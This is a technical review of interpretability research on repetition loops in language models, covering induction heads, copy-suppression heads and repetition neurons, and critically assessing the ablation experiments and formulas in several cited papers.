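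There is good evidence that induction heads promote copied tokens, though copying depends on more heads than the simple circuit suggests. Olsson and colleagues showed by ablation that small models lose much of their in-context learning without induction heads, but they had no ablations for their large models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much GPT-2 Small's ability to copy from its context depends on different groups of heads. Freezing the output of one group of thirty removed 94.7% of that ability, while freezing random groups of the same kind typically removed 1.9%. The five heads in the group that behavioural tests identify as induction heads accounted for only 60.8%. Most of the other heads in the group had almost no effect when tested one at a time.

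An experiment that switches off a single induction head can easily miss the effect of such heads on copying. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), switching off the top induction head clearly hurt copying in a small OPT model and two Pythia models, but had a weak or non-significant effect in the GPT-2 family. The feed-forward block in the same layer mattered at least as much as the head. Heads can also compensate for each other. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes a 160-million-parameter Pythia model in which some heads grew stronger as others grew weaker.

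Şahin and colleagues intervened much earlier, during training. They trained a one-billion-parameter model but excluded from the training objective any token that completed a two-token sequence already present in the context, which removed 31.7% of tokens. The resulting model had fewer and weaker induction heads. After 5,000 steps, it continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random, scored 93.5%, so training on fewer tokens did not explain the drop in copying. The first model also copied less in the text it generated, but Şahin and colleagues did not measure how often it looped.

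### Asking a model to repeat a word 512 times

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, tried to show that induction heads take over the output during a loop. They used five models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model to repeat a token 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 times. For requests above 8, they wrote the first eight copies into the answer themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about how loops start.

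The models mostly wrote more copies than the prompt requested. Beyond a certain number the excess grew dramatically, and some answers ran past the length limit. Common words and numbers triggered this more easily than rare tokens, which the models often stopped repeating too soon. Because the models usually overshot, Wang and colleagues attribute the excess to a loss of control over the output rather than to poor counting. But overshooting doesn't rule out poor counting, since a model that fails to detect when it has reached 512 could also continue past it.

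To identify the induction heads, the team used activation patching on a separate task. They built strings of random tokens that contained the pair A B and ended in A, so that B was the right continuation. In a corrupted version, a random token replaced B, which left nothing to copy. They then ran the corrupted version once for each head, restoring only that head's activity from the intact run. The head's importance is

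I = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_corrupt) / (ℓ_clean − ℓ_corrupt)

where each ℓ is the logit of B in that run. For example, if the logit is 10 in the intact run, 2 in the corrupted run and 4 with one head restored, I is 0.25, which means that the head brought back a quarter of the lost signal. Wang and colleagues counted the top 2% of heads as induction heads, or about 20 of the 1,024 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

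Their measure of dominance, which they call the toxicity ratio, is the share of total importance that belongs to these heads at step t of the output:

τₜ = Σ |Iₜ| over induction heads / Σ |Iₜ| over all heads

They call a step toxic when τ is at least 0.65, but give no derivation for this threshold. The formula also requires a corrupted text for comparison, and they do not explain which one they use at each step of a real answer.

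In Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio rose sharply while the model repeated a token and stayed fairly low while it answered questions from two standard benchmarks. Entropy fell much faster in toxic conditions:

| Condition | Entropy at the start | Rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| τ below 0.5 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| τ at least 0.65 | 4.8 | 1.7 |

This supports the claim that induction heads dominate during repetition, at least in one model. It is weaker evidence that their dominance prevents the model from stopping, because heads that copy will matter most whenever the next token is a copy, including when the user wants one. A better comparison would be with repetition that ends correctly, such as when a model writes a word eight times and stops. If the ratio is just as high there, dominance alone cannot explain why the longer answers fail to stop.

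Wang and colleagues add two mathematical results, with informal proofs. One is that τ does not fall, on average, once it has crossed the threshold. Its proof describes the feedback in words (copying lowers entropy, which favours more copying) and so assumes most of what it should establish. The other is that entropy H collapses:

E[H(pₜ) − H(pₜ₊₁)] ≥ k · τₜ · log|V|

Here pₜ is the distribution over the next token, |V| is the vocabulary size and k is a positive constant. This cannot hold throughout a loop, because with τ at 0.65 or more, entropy would have to drop by at least a fixed amount at every step and would soon fall below zero, which is impossible.

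The proofs do not explain the measured fall in entropy. The derivation wrongly assumes that the entropy before the step is log|V|, its highest possible value. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that is about 11.9 in natural-log units, far above the 4.8 in the table. The derivation also assumes that the other heads hardly count, although they still have 35% of the importance at the threshold.

### Scaling the heads down

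If induction heads sustain a loop, weakening them should end it. Wang and colleagues divided the output of each induction head at step t by log(t + c), with c = 2, and left all other heads alone. The divisor is about 4.6 at step 100 and 6.2 at step 512, so the heads fade as the answer grows. On the assumption that a head's importance shrinks in proportion to its output, they calculate the new ratio as

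τ′ = τ / ((1 − τ) · log(t + c) + τ)

A ratio of 0.65 at step 100 would fall to 0.29. The formula also assumes that the remaining heads do not compensate, which is doubtful because heads often do.

According to the paper's text, the scaled Qwen2.5-7B accurately followed requests for up to 512 copies, but the table gives a final count of 118.9 tokens for a request of 512, less than a quarter of the target. If the table is right, the method overcorrected an answer that had been far too long.

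In the same table, halving the heads' output throughout did not stop the runaway repetition, so a moderate reduction is not enough. Dividing by t, a much larger reduction than the logarithm, gave 186.7 tokens. Repetition therefore did not decrease steadily as the heads became weaker, although the theory suggests it should.

The loop ended, which is some evidence that the heads help sustain it. But Wang and colleagues did not report the effect of scaling down an equal number of other heads, so general damage to the model could account for part of the result. The scaling also depends only on the length of the answer, so it weakens copying late in any long text, repetitive or not. Wang and colleagues found little harm to ordinary writing, with perplexity rising from 2.21 to 2.25. But perplexity is an average over all tokens, so it could change little even if the model did worse in the few places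 where exact copying matters.

### Switching heads off during a loop

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, compared induction heads with other heads. They collected 100 texts in which Llama-3.1-8B had become repetitive under greedy decoding, then generated them again with a set of heads switched off from the point where the repetition began. Nobody had asked the model to repeat anything, so these cases are closer to the loops users encounter.

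Switching off the 31 heads (3%) with the highest prefix-matching scores sharply reduced repetition. Switching off random heads also reduced it somewhat, so some of the reduction comes from disturbing the model at all. This makes sense if a loop depends on the model picking the repeated token at every step.

When Doan and colleagues switched off larger shares of the induction heads, repetition increased again. They take this to mean that only a small subset of heads is responsible. But the larger sets may have included heads that work against copying, since the team selected heads by where they attend and not by how they affect the logits. A badly damaged model may also repeat itself for unrelated reasons.

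Removing the 31 heads also made the model much worse at learning from its prompt. In one test, the model saw ten labelled examples and had to decide whether a new sequence, such as "XHXH", followed the same pattern. Without the heads, its success rate on sequences that did follow the pattern fell by 53 to 77 percentage points, depending on the task.

That drawback may be smaller if a model never comes to rely on induction heads. Şahin and colleagues tested their model on 34 tasks in which the answer was not simply a copy, such as naming the capital of a new country after a few examples. Its average accuracy was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the examples never contained the right answer, it scored 22.1%, against 15.1% for the ordinary model. These results also weaken Olsson and colleagues' broader proposal that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

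Doan and colleagues suggest that induction heads detect repetition and then activate repetition neurons, which enforce it. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) reports that these heads and neurons are in similar layers in Gemma-2B, but not clearly so in Pythia or LLaMA.

Researchers usually need special software to change a model's activity as it writes, and this software can affect how often the model loops. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B fell into loops in 13% of episodes under such software and in fewer than 1% under the ordinary program, with identical weights. Switching off a component did not change the 13% rate. A researcher who compared altered output from the special software with normal output from the ordinary program could mistake the difference for an effect of switching off the component.

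### Removing the text they copy from

In a newer experiment, reported in *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed what the attention heads read, without changing the heads themselves. They studied Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B on prompts designed to cause loops, with greedy decoding and a limit of 2,500 tokens. As a loop set in, some attention heads concentrated on a short stretch of recent text and kept attending to it.

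A transformer normally stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. When LoopGuard detects a loop in the output, it deletes the stored entries for the repetitive stretch and keeps those for the start of the prompt, a sparse sample of older text and some recent text that isn't repetitive. This reduced the share of looping answers from 93.5–100% to 1.3–2.7%.

Deleting other parts of the context did not help stop the loops. With one standard method, which keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, at least 97% of answers looped. Another, which keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, did slightly worse, probably because repeated tokens attract attention. The loop evidently depends on the model having access to recent copies of the repeated text. The experiment cannot show that induction heads in particular are responsible, because deleting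 entries removes them for every head.

Xu, Wu and colleagues count an answer as a loop only if it runs to at least 2,480 tokens, so an answer that loops for a while but ends sooner is not counted. The answers still became much less repetitive, with the share of distinct tokens rising from about a tenth to about half. LoopGuard usually had to intervene three to five times per answer. Removing the copies breaks a loop, but the model often enters another for the same reason.

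### More repetition without induction heads

In a small independent experiment on GPT-2 Small, switching off the six strongest induction heads made the output more repetitive, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The local repetition rate, which is based on how many tokens recur within short stretches of text, rose by 0.31 on average, while switching off six other heads lowered it by 0.02. The increase was largest with about four induction heads switched off and shrank as more were switched off. GPT-2 Medium showed a similar but weaker effect.

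For one prompt, "The capital of India is", the intact model's first word was "home" and the altered model's was "India". The induction circuit described above could not have supplied "India", because "is" had not occurred before. Some other part of the model must raise the probability of words already in the context, and it seems to have more influence when the induction heads are inactive.

A passage that mentions India in every sentence would have a high local repetition rate even if no sentence repeated, so the rate does not measure loops. The experiment also began with ordinary prompts, whereas Doan and colleagues intervened once repetition was under way. Both results could be correct if induction heads help to sustain exact loops but at other times help a model to avoid repeating single words. This explanation is a guess. The evidence against the theory comes from two small, old models,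 but it does show that switching off induction heads does not reliably prevent repetition in general.

### Heads that suppress copying

Some heads suppress copying. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them in GPT-2 Small, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7). When the model is given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the context. L10H7 attends back to that "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

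The team checked this mechanism against the head's weights. For 95.72% of tokens in the vocabulary, a prediction of the token made the head attend to it more than to any other token. For 84.70%, attending to the token put it among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. The team then removed everything the head does except these two operations, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained.

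On repeated random tokens, L10H7 lowered the correct next token's logit more than any other head did. *Tracing Facts or just Copies* (2025) describes a disagreement over whether such heads suppress only false statements in a prompt or copying in general. Random tokens are neither true nor false, so this result supports the view that these heads suppress copying in general.

L10H7 also raises the entropy of the output, while most heads lower it. It should therefore counteract repetition during a loop, and do so more strongly as the model becomes more confident of the next copy. GPT-2 models still loop readily, probably because suppression can lower a token's logit and still leave it the highest. McDougall and colleagues saw this in a task where the model has to pick the right name. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, so suppression of this kind doesn't change its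 output.

Suppression also causes some of the self-repair that makes ablation results hard to interpret. If a researcher switches off a head that promotes a copied token, the suppressing heads suppress that token less, which restores part of its lost probability. In the naming task, McDougall and colleagues switched off three copying heads and found that L10H7 and one other suppressing head accounted for 39% of the model's recovery.

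In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed the two kinds of head through the training of three Pythia models. They used the same naming task, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. Early in training, the models preferred the repeated name. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model favoured the right name only 31.7% of the time, although its general predictions were still improving.

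At that stage, a group of copying heads was already promoting the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' output with an average from sentences without a repeated name, the model's preference for the right answer improved. The head that would later suppress the repeated name was barely active and gave it less than 1% of its attention. A thousand training steps later, it gave the name 85%. They then transplanted the fully trained version of this head into the early model, which closed 35% to 68% of the gap to the finished model, depending on model size.

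Pythia thus learned to copy before it learned to suppress copying. The experiment involved names rather than loops. If the same balance between copying and suppression governs loops, these models should loop less once the suppressing head becomes active during training, which would be simple to test on their public early checkpoints.

The balance may also depend on how a loop began. In Pythia-1.4B, Mahaut and Franzon found heads that favoured breaking the loop when the prompt had induced it, but none that did so significantly when it arose from ordinary text.

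## Loops that start from ordinary text and loops copied from a prompt

When a prompt contains the same sentence twice, a third copy is a reasonable continuation. A model may also start looping after an ordinary paragraph that gives no basis for repetition, and the two outputs can match token for token. Mahaut and Franzon investigated whether identical loops also have the same cause inside the model.

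### Producing the same loop in two ways

Mahaut and Franzon cut short 16,000 sentences from the Pile, a public text collection, and had Pythia-1.4B continue them with greedy decoding. About 82% of the continuations became loops. The researchers then built matching prompts that already contained the repeated sequence twice, and all of these led to loops.

Mahaut and Franzon call a loop natural if it starts from ordinary text, and in-context if the prompt already contains the repetition. In one natural loop, the original text was "Justice League Doom Movie 720p HD Free Download", and the model wrote "Mortal Kombat: Legacy 720p HD Free Download" again and again. The matching in-context prompt used the Mortal Kombat line, and the model kept repeating it.

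"Copied" would be a more precise label than "in-context" for loops that repeat text from the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ablated attention heads in 12 language models and found that learning from a few examples depended mainly on function-vector heads, which encode the task the examples illustrate. Induction heads mattered less, especially in larger models. The prompts for copied loops contain no task except repetition, so they provide little evidence about in-context learning in general.

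Mahaut and Franzon also tested a smaller and a larger Pythia model on 1,000 sentences each. The 70-million-parameter model looped on 98.9% of ordinary prompts, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model on 83.1%. Only the smallest model looped noticeably more than the others, since the rate did not drop between 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Mahaut and Franzon nevertheless take the results as confirmation that smaller models loop more.

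In loops that started from ordinary text, the model gave the repeated tokens high probabilities from the early cycles, and the entropy of its predictions was low. In loops copied from a prompt, these probabilities started low and rose sharply around the second cycle. By the later cycles, they were close to 1 in both conditions.

Part of the early difference comes from the experimental design. Greedy decoding produced the natural loop, so every token in it was the model's top choice from the start. The matching prompt presents the same words without the text that led to them, and "Mortal Kombat" is hard to predict without that context. The gap in early confidence is therefore weak evidence for two mechanisms.

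### How each attention head votes

Better evidence comes from the attention heads. Mahaut and Franzon compared each head's direct contribution to the logit of the token that would continue the loop with its contribution to the logit of one that would break it. The difference is a contrast score:

vote = (head's contribution to the continuing token) − (head's contribution to the breaking token)

An attention head that adds 0.9 to the logit of "Kombat" and 0.2 to that of a rival token raises Kombat's lead by 0.7, which favours the loop. A head that adds 0.1 to "Kombat" and 0.5 to the rival reduces that lead by 0.4. The model's choice between the two tokens depends on the sum of all such contributions, including those of the feed-forward layers.

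When Pythia-1.4B fell into a loop from ordinary text, attention heads across much of the model favoured repetition from early on. When it copied a loop from its prompt, a few heads produced most of the repetition, while the heads that opposed repetition became more active as the text went on. Some heads supported both kinds of loop and others only one. The shared heads peaked about two cycles later in loops that started from ordinary text.

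Mahaut and Franzon interpret this to mean that the model at first uses broad information from the context in a natural loop, but uses a narrow copying procedure from the start in a copied loop. As a natural loop fills the context with copies of itself, the model may switch to copying there too.

The delay could also have a simpler explanation. A copying prompt contains two copies before the model writes anything, whereas in a natural loop the model has to generate them itself. Unless the cycle count includes the copies in the prompt, the shared heads may work the same way in both conditions but need two copies in the context.

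The separation also depends on the model. Pythia-70M relied heavily on the same two heads in both conditions, and their activity jumped at the second cycle. Pythia-6.9B's results looked more like those of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, but Mahaut and Franzon ran it at reduced numerical precision and warn that this may have affected the head measurements.

### Votes without ablation

A vote measures only what a head adds directly to the output. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head passes information to a later head and may add nothing to the logit of the next loop token, so its vote could be zero even if the loop would stop without it.

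Conversely, a head that makes a large direct contribution to a loop may be dispensable, because the rest of the network can compensate for its loss. Rushing (2024) switched off individual heads in seven models, including three from the Pythia family, and measured how much of each head's direct contribution the rest of the network restored. This self-repair appeared in many later layers, but the amount varied from head to head.

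The missing test could resemble the one in *Llama See, Llama Do*, which examines contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour tokens that have already appeared in its prompt, even irrelevant ones. The researchers searched for the responsible attention heads by learning which ones to mask, then set those heads' outputs to zero. This made the effect much weaker, and the model answered more as it would without the distracting text.

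An equivalent test for loops would switch off the heads specific to copied loops while the model is in a natural loop, and switch off the heads specific to natural loops while it is in a copied one. If the mechanisms are separate, switching off either set of heads should stop only the kind of loop that set is specific to.

The closest existing result suggests that the two kinds of loop are unlikely to have completely separate mechanisms. Doan and colleagues made spontaneous loops in Llama-3.1-8B much rarer by switching off induction heads, but they intervened only after repetition had begun. Natural loops may therefore start without these heads and still need them to continue. That would fit the late peak of the shared heads in Pythia, although the two experiments used different models.

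### How the loops respond to random sampling

Mahaut and Franzon also disturbed the loops with top-p sampling. They varied the number of copies already in the prompt and the threshold p, which keeps sampling close to greedy decoding when it is low. They checked whether the output still looped and compared its repeated sequence with the one from greedy decoding. They measured similarity with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order and equals 1 for identical texts.

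With few copies in the prompt and a threshold below 0.5, nearly all outputs still looped, but often on different words from the greedy output. Their similarity to the greedy wording fell below 0.5 for copied loops and below 0.25 for natural loops. With more copies in the prompt, copied loops stayed close to the greedy wording even at high thresholds. Natural loops also tended to persist, but their wording varied more.

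In the film example, the natural prompt still produced a loop at a threshold of 0.2, but the repeated line was now about the Justice League film. At 0.6, the model began a sentence about a DC Comics film with a strong female lead. The copying prompt, by contrast, produced the same Mortal Kombat loop at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.

This suggests that some natural loops depend little on the particular words, so blocking one sentence may just lead the model to repeat another. LoopGuard similarly had to intervene several times per answer. It is less clear that the result reveals a second mechanism. The natural prompt still contains the original text, which has other phrases to repeat, while the copying prompt has only one, so a single copying mechanism might produce more varied loops from the natural prompt because it had more to copy.

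### Repetition as a fallback

A later version of Mahaut and Franzon's paper follows both kinds of loop through training. Natural loops appear early and have no well-defined circuit, while the attention heads responsible for copied loops gradually specialize. During natural loops, attention goes disproportionately to tokens that carry little information. The researchers suggest that the model falls back on repetition when it can't retrieve anything relevant from the context.

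Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, had already proposed that models fall back on repetition under epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty due to lack of knowledge). A model that cannot produce a new fact may repeat an old one, rephrase it or make something up. Ivgi and colleagues regard exact repetition as the simplest of these responses and hallucination, the invention of plausible falsehoods, as the most complex.

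To create uncertainty, the team wrote 95 questions with at most 15 correct answers each and asked the model for 25 answers. One prompt began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings". The rings have five colours, so at least 20 entries had to be wrong or repeated unless the model stopped early. They labelled each entry as correct, hallucinated or repeated, and used greedy decoding for most tests.

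Smaller models mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones hallucinated more. This pattern held even when the prompt gave no number instead of asking for 25 answers. As the Pythia models grew, the average count of repeated facts then fell from 16.4 to 9.7, and hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions also tended to repeat less and hallucinate more.

Sampling led to a similar trade-off. When Ivgi and colleagues raised the temperature for Pythia-12B, the model repeated itself less, but it hallucinated more and produced fewer correct facts. Randomness can stop a model from repeating "blue" in a list of Olympic colours without giving it another correct colour to add.

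The same order appeared within single answers, which usually went from correct facts to hallucinations and then to repetitions. To test this, the team gave correct facts the label 3, hallucinations 2 and repetitions 1, and calculated

ShiftScore = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ 1[fᵢ₊₁ ≥ fᵢ]

where fᵢ is the label of fact i and n is the number of facts. The scores differed from those expected of a random order, with p-values below 10⁻⁸. But the formula, as printed, is poor at detecting the direction of the change. An answer with 25 facts that passes through all three types in the proposed order scores 22/24, or 0.92. The reverse order scores 1. A high score therefore shows mainly that facts of the same type come in runs.

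The plotted answers do shift in the proposed direction, but part of that shift is unavoidable because the first fact can't be a repetition and correct answers eventually run out. As the list grows, the model also has more facts to repeat, so the move from invention to repetition could reflect a longer context as well as greater uncertainty.

Biographies are a more natural test because the prompt doesn't ask for a fixed number of facts. For little-known people, Pythia models showed the same fallbacks and the same change with model size. The biographies also became repetitive gradually. After about 150 tokens, fewer than half of the tokens in weaker models' biographies were distinct, compared with typically 70% to 80% in Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens.

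The training results fit the later version of Mahaut and Franzon's paper. After 2 to 4 billion tokens of training, Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated facts. With more training, it gave more correct answers and more hallucinations. Something similar can happen when researchers damage a trained model. The LessWrong post on ablating induction heads reports that removing these heads from GPT-2 increased local repetition and made the output resemble that of older language models. If a weaker model falls back on simpler behaviour, we would expect it to repeat more.

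However, early repetition does not prove that copying heads are absent. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider found in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that a simple equation based on batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. Researchers could use it to choose checkpoints from before that point and see whether natural loops already occur, since loops that early could not depend on induction heads.

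### From uncertainty to near-certainty

The low entropy of natural loops is compatible with the fallback idea, because a model can lack the knowledge to continue correctly and still assign its next token a probability close to one. For example, a model may be unable to identify the sixth colour in a list and still predict with near certainty that the list will continue with "blue".

The change can happen within a few lines. Suppose the model has named all five Olympic colours and eight colours are now about equally likely to come next, so the entropy is 3 bits. If "blue" is slightly ahead, greedy decoding picks it. The context already contains an earlier "blue" followed by "yellow", so the model can continue with "yellow". After several repetitions, self-reinforcement may have raised the next colour's probability to 0.99. If the other seven colours share the rest, the entropy is about 0.1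 bits, although the repetitions have added no information about the Olympic rings.

Ivgi and colleagues note that a fallback, once chosen, may raise the logits of certain tokens and so hide the uncertainty that led to it. This makes their hypothesis harder to test, because low entropy would not count against it even though high entropy would support it. They also inferred uncertainty from the difficulty of the questions rather than measuring it independently.

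The film example suggests that the model was uncertain before it began to loop. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.2 can differ from greedy decoding only where the most likely token has a probability below 0.2. The two outputs from the natural prompt differed, so the model must have been that unsure at the point where they diverged. Both outputs still ended in loops. This is only one example, but measuring entropy just before the first repeated token across all 16,000 prompts would show whether natural loops usually start this way.

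Another test could use the model that Şahin and colleagues trained to copy less, which still developed function-vector heads. If natural loops start as a fallback and need copying heads only to continue, this model should still repeat itself when it runs out of answers, but less exactly, and its loops should be easier to interrupt. If it hardly repeats itself, copying heads are probably involved from the start.

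## Neurons that become active during repetition

Induction heads can supply the next token of a loop, but feed-forward neurons also contribute to the logits, and some of them become much more active once a text begins to repeat. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui look for these neurons by comparing activity just before and just after the onset of repetition, which they place at the start of the second copy:

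Δ = (mean activation in the 30 tokens after onset) − (mean activation in the 30 tokens before onset)

They average both terms over many looping texts and call the neurons with the highest Δ "repetition neurons". For example, a neuron that averages 0.2 before the onset and 1.1 after it has a Δ of 0.9. In the South Crater loop, the 30 tokens before the onset would include the whole first copy of the sentence, so a neuron that only responds to the word "Crater" would be active in both windows, which keeps its Δ down.

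### Where the neurons are

Hiraoka and Inui collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models: Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and the Japanese model LLM-jp-3-1.8B. A text counted as looping if the same ten-token sequence appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens.

Only a few neurons in each model had a very high Δ. In Gemma-2B, the activity of the top four kept rising through the 30 tokens after repetition began, so they seem to respond to the build-up of repetition, not just its start.

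To see where these neurons are, Hiraoka and Inui took the top 0.5%, or about 1,475 neurons in Gemma-2B. In all four models, the last layer had the most, with a smaller peak in the middle layers. They suggest that the middle neurons detect repetition and the last-layer neurons make the model copy. Not all models may have both peaks, since the repetition neurons of the larger Gemma-7B were mainly in the last layer.

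If attention heads drive these neurons, the two might be in similar layers. In the three English models, the researchers compared the neurons' distribution across layers with that of induction heads, which attend to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token, and self-finding heads, which attend to the earlier occurrence itself. In Gemma-2B, the neurons shared two peaks with induction heads and one of those two with self-finding heads. But induction heads were most common in layer 14 of 18, and repetition neurons in layer 18. In Pythia and LLaMA, the neurons' distribution did not match that of induction heads well, though some of the neurons' early peaks matched those of self-finding heads.

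The comparison provides little evidence for or against a causal link. A neuron's input can include what any earlier layer has added to the residual stream, so an attention head could activate a neuron many layers later.

### Switching the neurons off and on

To test whether the repetition neurons cause looping, Hiraoka and Inui took 100 new looping texts from each model and regenerated them with these neurons set to zero from the onset. This removed repetition in up to 25% of the texts, more than switching off random neurons did, and in 35% with the best settings for Gemma-2B. Choosing the neurons using windows of 10 or 15 tokens worked better than using windows of 30, which may mean that the neurons that respond early in a loop matter most. The effect was weaker in Gemma-7B.

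In one successful case, Gemma-2B was listing things to love about a home and got stuck repeating "The driveway?". With its top 600 repetition neurons turned off, it stopped listing and continued in ordinary sentences.

They also tried the reverse, taking 100 texts without loops from each model and adding 1.0 to the activity of the repetition neurons from the 51st token onwards. Loops became more common as more of these neurons were activated, and activating them produced more loops than activating random neurons.

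The altered model did not start copying immediately. In an example about kitchen sinks, the intervention began just after the first word of a sentence. Gemma-2B still finished that sentence exactly as it had without the intervention, writing that a stainless steel drain "is a great way to add a touch of class to your kitchen". The normal model then began a new sentence with "It is". The altered model instead repeated a sentence from before the intervention, "Stainless steel sinks are also very durable and easy to clean", and then alternated between that sentence and the one about the drain.

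Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the neurons make the model more likely to copy earlier text, rather than to produce words that are easy to repeat. In the example, the phrase about a touch of class had appeared earlier in the text, followed by the sentence about durable sinks, so induction heads would have had a long match to copy from in both runs. The extra neuron activity may have been enough to make the model repeat the sentence about sinks, since several continuations are often about equally likely at the start of a sentence. This is a guess from one example, but if it is right, these neurons help start loops as well as continue them.

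### Does the activity cause the loops?

Repetition neurons are the main cause of loops only if they respond to repetition itself, their activity makes repetition more likely, this effect is specific to them, and it accounts for most loops.

The evidence that these neurons respond to repetition is fairly good, because their activity rises as a loop continues. But looping text also becomes very predictable, so a neuron that responds to the model's confidence would show the same rise.

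A neuron that becomes active during repetition might work against the loop. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) tested GPT-2 Small on 100-token passages, each repeated once. The last-layer neurons whose activity changed most on the second pass were entropy neurons, which regulate how confident the model is. An entropy neuron adds a vector that hardly affects the logits directly but makes the residual stream larger. The rescaling step before the output then shrinks all the logits together.

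This works much like a higher temperature. In the earlier example, where "located" had a logit of 8 and its rivals had 1 and 0, halving the logits would lower its probability from 0.9988 to 0.954, but it would still be the most likely token. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped the strongest entropy neuron from rising above its first-pass average, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%. The neuron was therefore active during repetition and lowered the model's confidence in the next copied token.

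This neuron would probably count as a repetition neuron if judged only by Δ. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in the last layer of Gemma 2B, where Hiraoka and Inui found the most repetition neurons, so the two sets of neurons may overlap. Switching off entropy neurons would rarely change the output under greedy decoding, because the ranking of the tokens stays nearly the same.

A score based on a neuron's effect avoids this problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, introduced the term "repetition neurons" and used a score of this kind on LLaMA2-7B. Let f(w) be the probability that the model writes a phrase a second time when a neuron's activity is w, with everything else unchanged. If its actual activity is w̄, its score is

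score = w̄ ∫₀¹ f′(αw̄) dα = f(w̄) − f(0)

which is the probability the phrase would lose if the neuron were off. They calculated the same score for the phrase's first, normal appearance and excluded neurons that ranked in the top 300 there too. This leaves out neurons that promote the phrase whether or not it is a repeat.

Switching off five of the remaining neurons reduced repetitive translations from Chinese to English by 8.57%. Switching off only the neurons found in all four translation directions reduced repetition by 19% to 39%, with almost no change in translation quality. But repetition was already rare. The 39% reduction, for German to English, lowered the rate from 0.18% of translations to 0.11%, so it could depend on very few sentences.

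It is less clear that the effect is specific to repetition neurons. In Hiraoka and Inui's experiment, activating random neurons also produced many loops, which they attribute partly to unstable internal states. Activating repetition neurons badly damaged the models. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose above 100 with 500 of them active in Gemma-2B and 800 in LLaMA-3.2-3B. Since damaged models tend to repeat themselves, repetition neurons might cause more loops than random neurons do because activating them does more damage. An experiment could test this by activating enough random neurons to raise perplexity to the same level, then comparing the number of loops.

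Most loops also survived the ablation. Hiraoka and Inui estimate that repetition neurons account for roughly 30% of the problem and don't identify the cause of the rest. Their estimate is rough because self-repair can keep a loop going after neurons that contributed to it are ablated. Attention heads could also sustain a loop by themselves. This is more plausible because Mahaut and Franzon found heads across much of Pythia-1.4B that promoted loops that began from ordinary text.

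### Less repetition without worse in-context learning

Switching off induction heads reduced loops in Llama-3.1-8B but badly damaged its ability to learn patterns from a prompt. The model has 458,752 neurons and only 1,024 heads, so Doan and colleagues hoped that neurons would allow more precise control. They used Hiraoka and Inui's score to find repetition neurons and divided them by depth. The middle group came from layers 40% to 60% of the way through the model, and the late group came from the last 20% of layers.

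They switched off 250 neurons at a time and tested how well the model recognized patterns after ten labelled examples. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often the model recognized a sequence that followed the pattern. The last column gives the result for the top 3% of induction heads.

| Pattern | Middle neurons | Late neurons | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| XHXH | −3.8 | −43.4 | −76.7 |
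| VDDD | −2.2 | −55.9 | −77.1 |
| XBVBX | −7.0 | −68.0 | −75.4 |
| fruit, then animal | −1.5 | −38.0 | −53.1 |
| vegetable, then vehicle | −5.2 | −59.3 | −63.2 |

The late repetition neurons were almost as important as the induction heads on some of these tasks. But removing them may have hurt performance partly by making the model more inclined to answer "no pattern", since the model also got better at rejecting sequences that did not follow the pattern.

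In the 100 looping texts, switching off late neurons reduced repetition by up to 40%. Switching off middle neurons also reduced it, while impairing pattern recognition much less. Doan and colleagues therefore recommend the middle neurons as the better target. The small impairment also counts against the idea that the middle neurons are the model's main detectors of repetition.

They then tried the method on ordinary tasks. With five examples in the prompt, removing the middle neurons raised the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) for classifying film reviews from 0.889 to 0.896, while removing the late ones lowered it to 0.857. In translation into English, removing the middle neurons changed the BLEU quality score by less than one point, while removing the late ones lowered it by 3.6 to 12.0 points. The late neurons mattered much less in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-13B, where the score changed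 by between −0.8 and +2.9 points.

The results don't show that the method reduces repetition in translation, although the paper claims that it does. Without the middle neurons, Llama-3.1-8B produced a slightly smaller share of distinct two-token sequences in all six tests, which means slightly more repetition. The evidence for the middle neurons' role in repetition comes mainly from the looping texts.

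When Doan and colleagues switched off induction heads and late repetition neurons together, pattern recognition fell by more than 90% on three of the five tasks. They take this as support for their proposal that the heads activate the neurons. But if the heads worked only through these neurons, switching off both should do little more harm than switching off the more important group alone. The extra damage is explained at least as well if the heads and neurons contribute partly independently.

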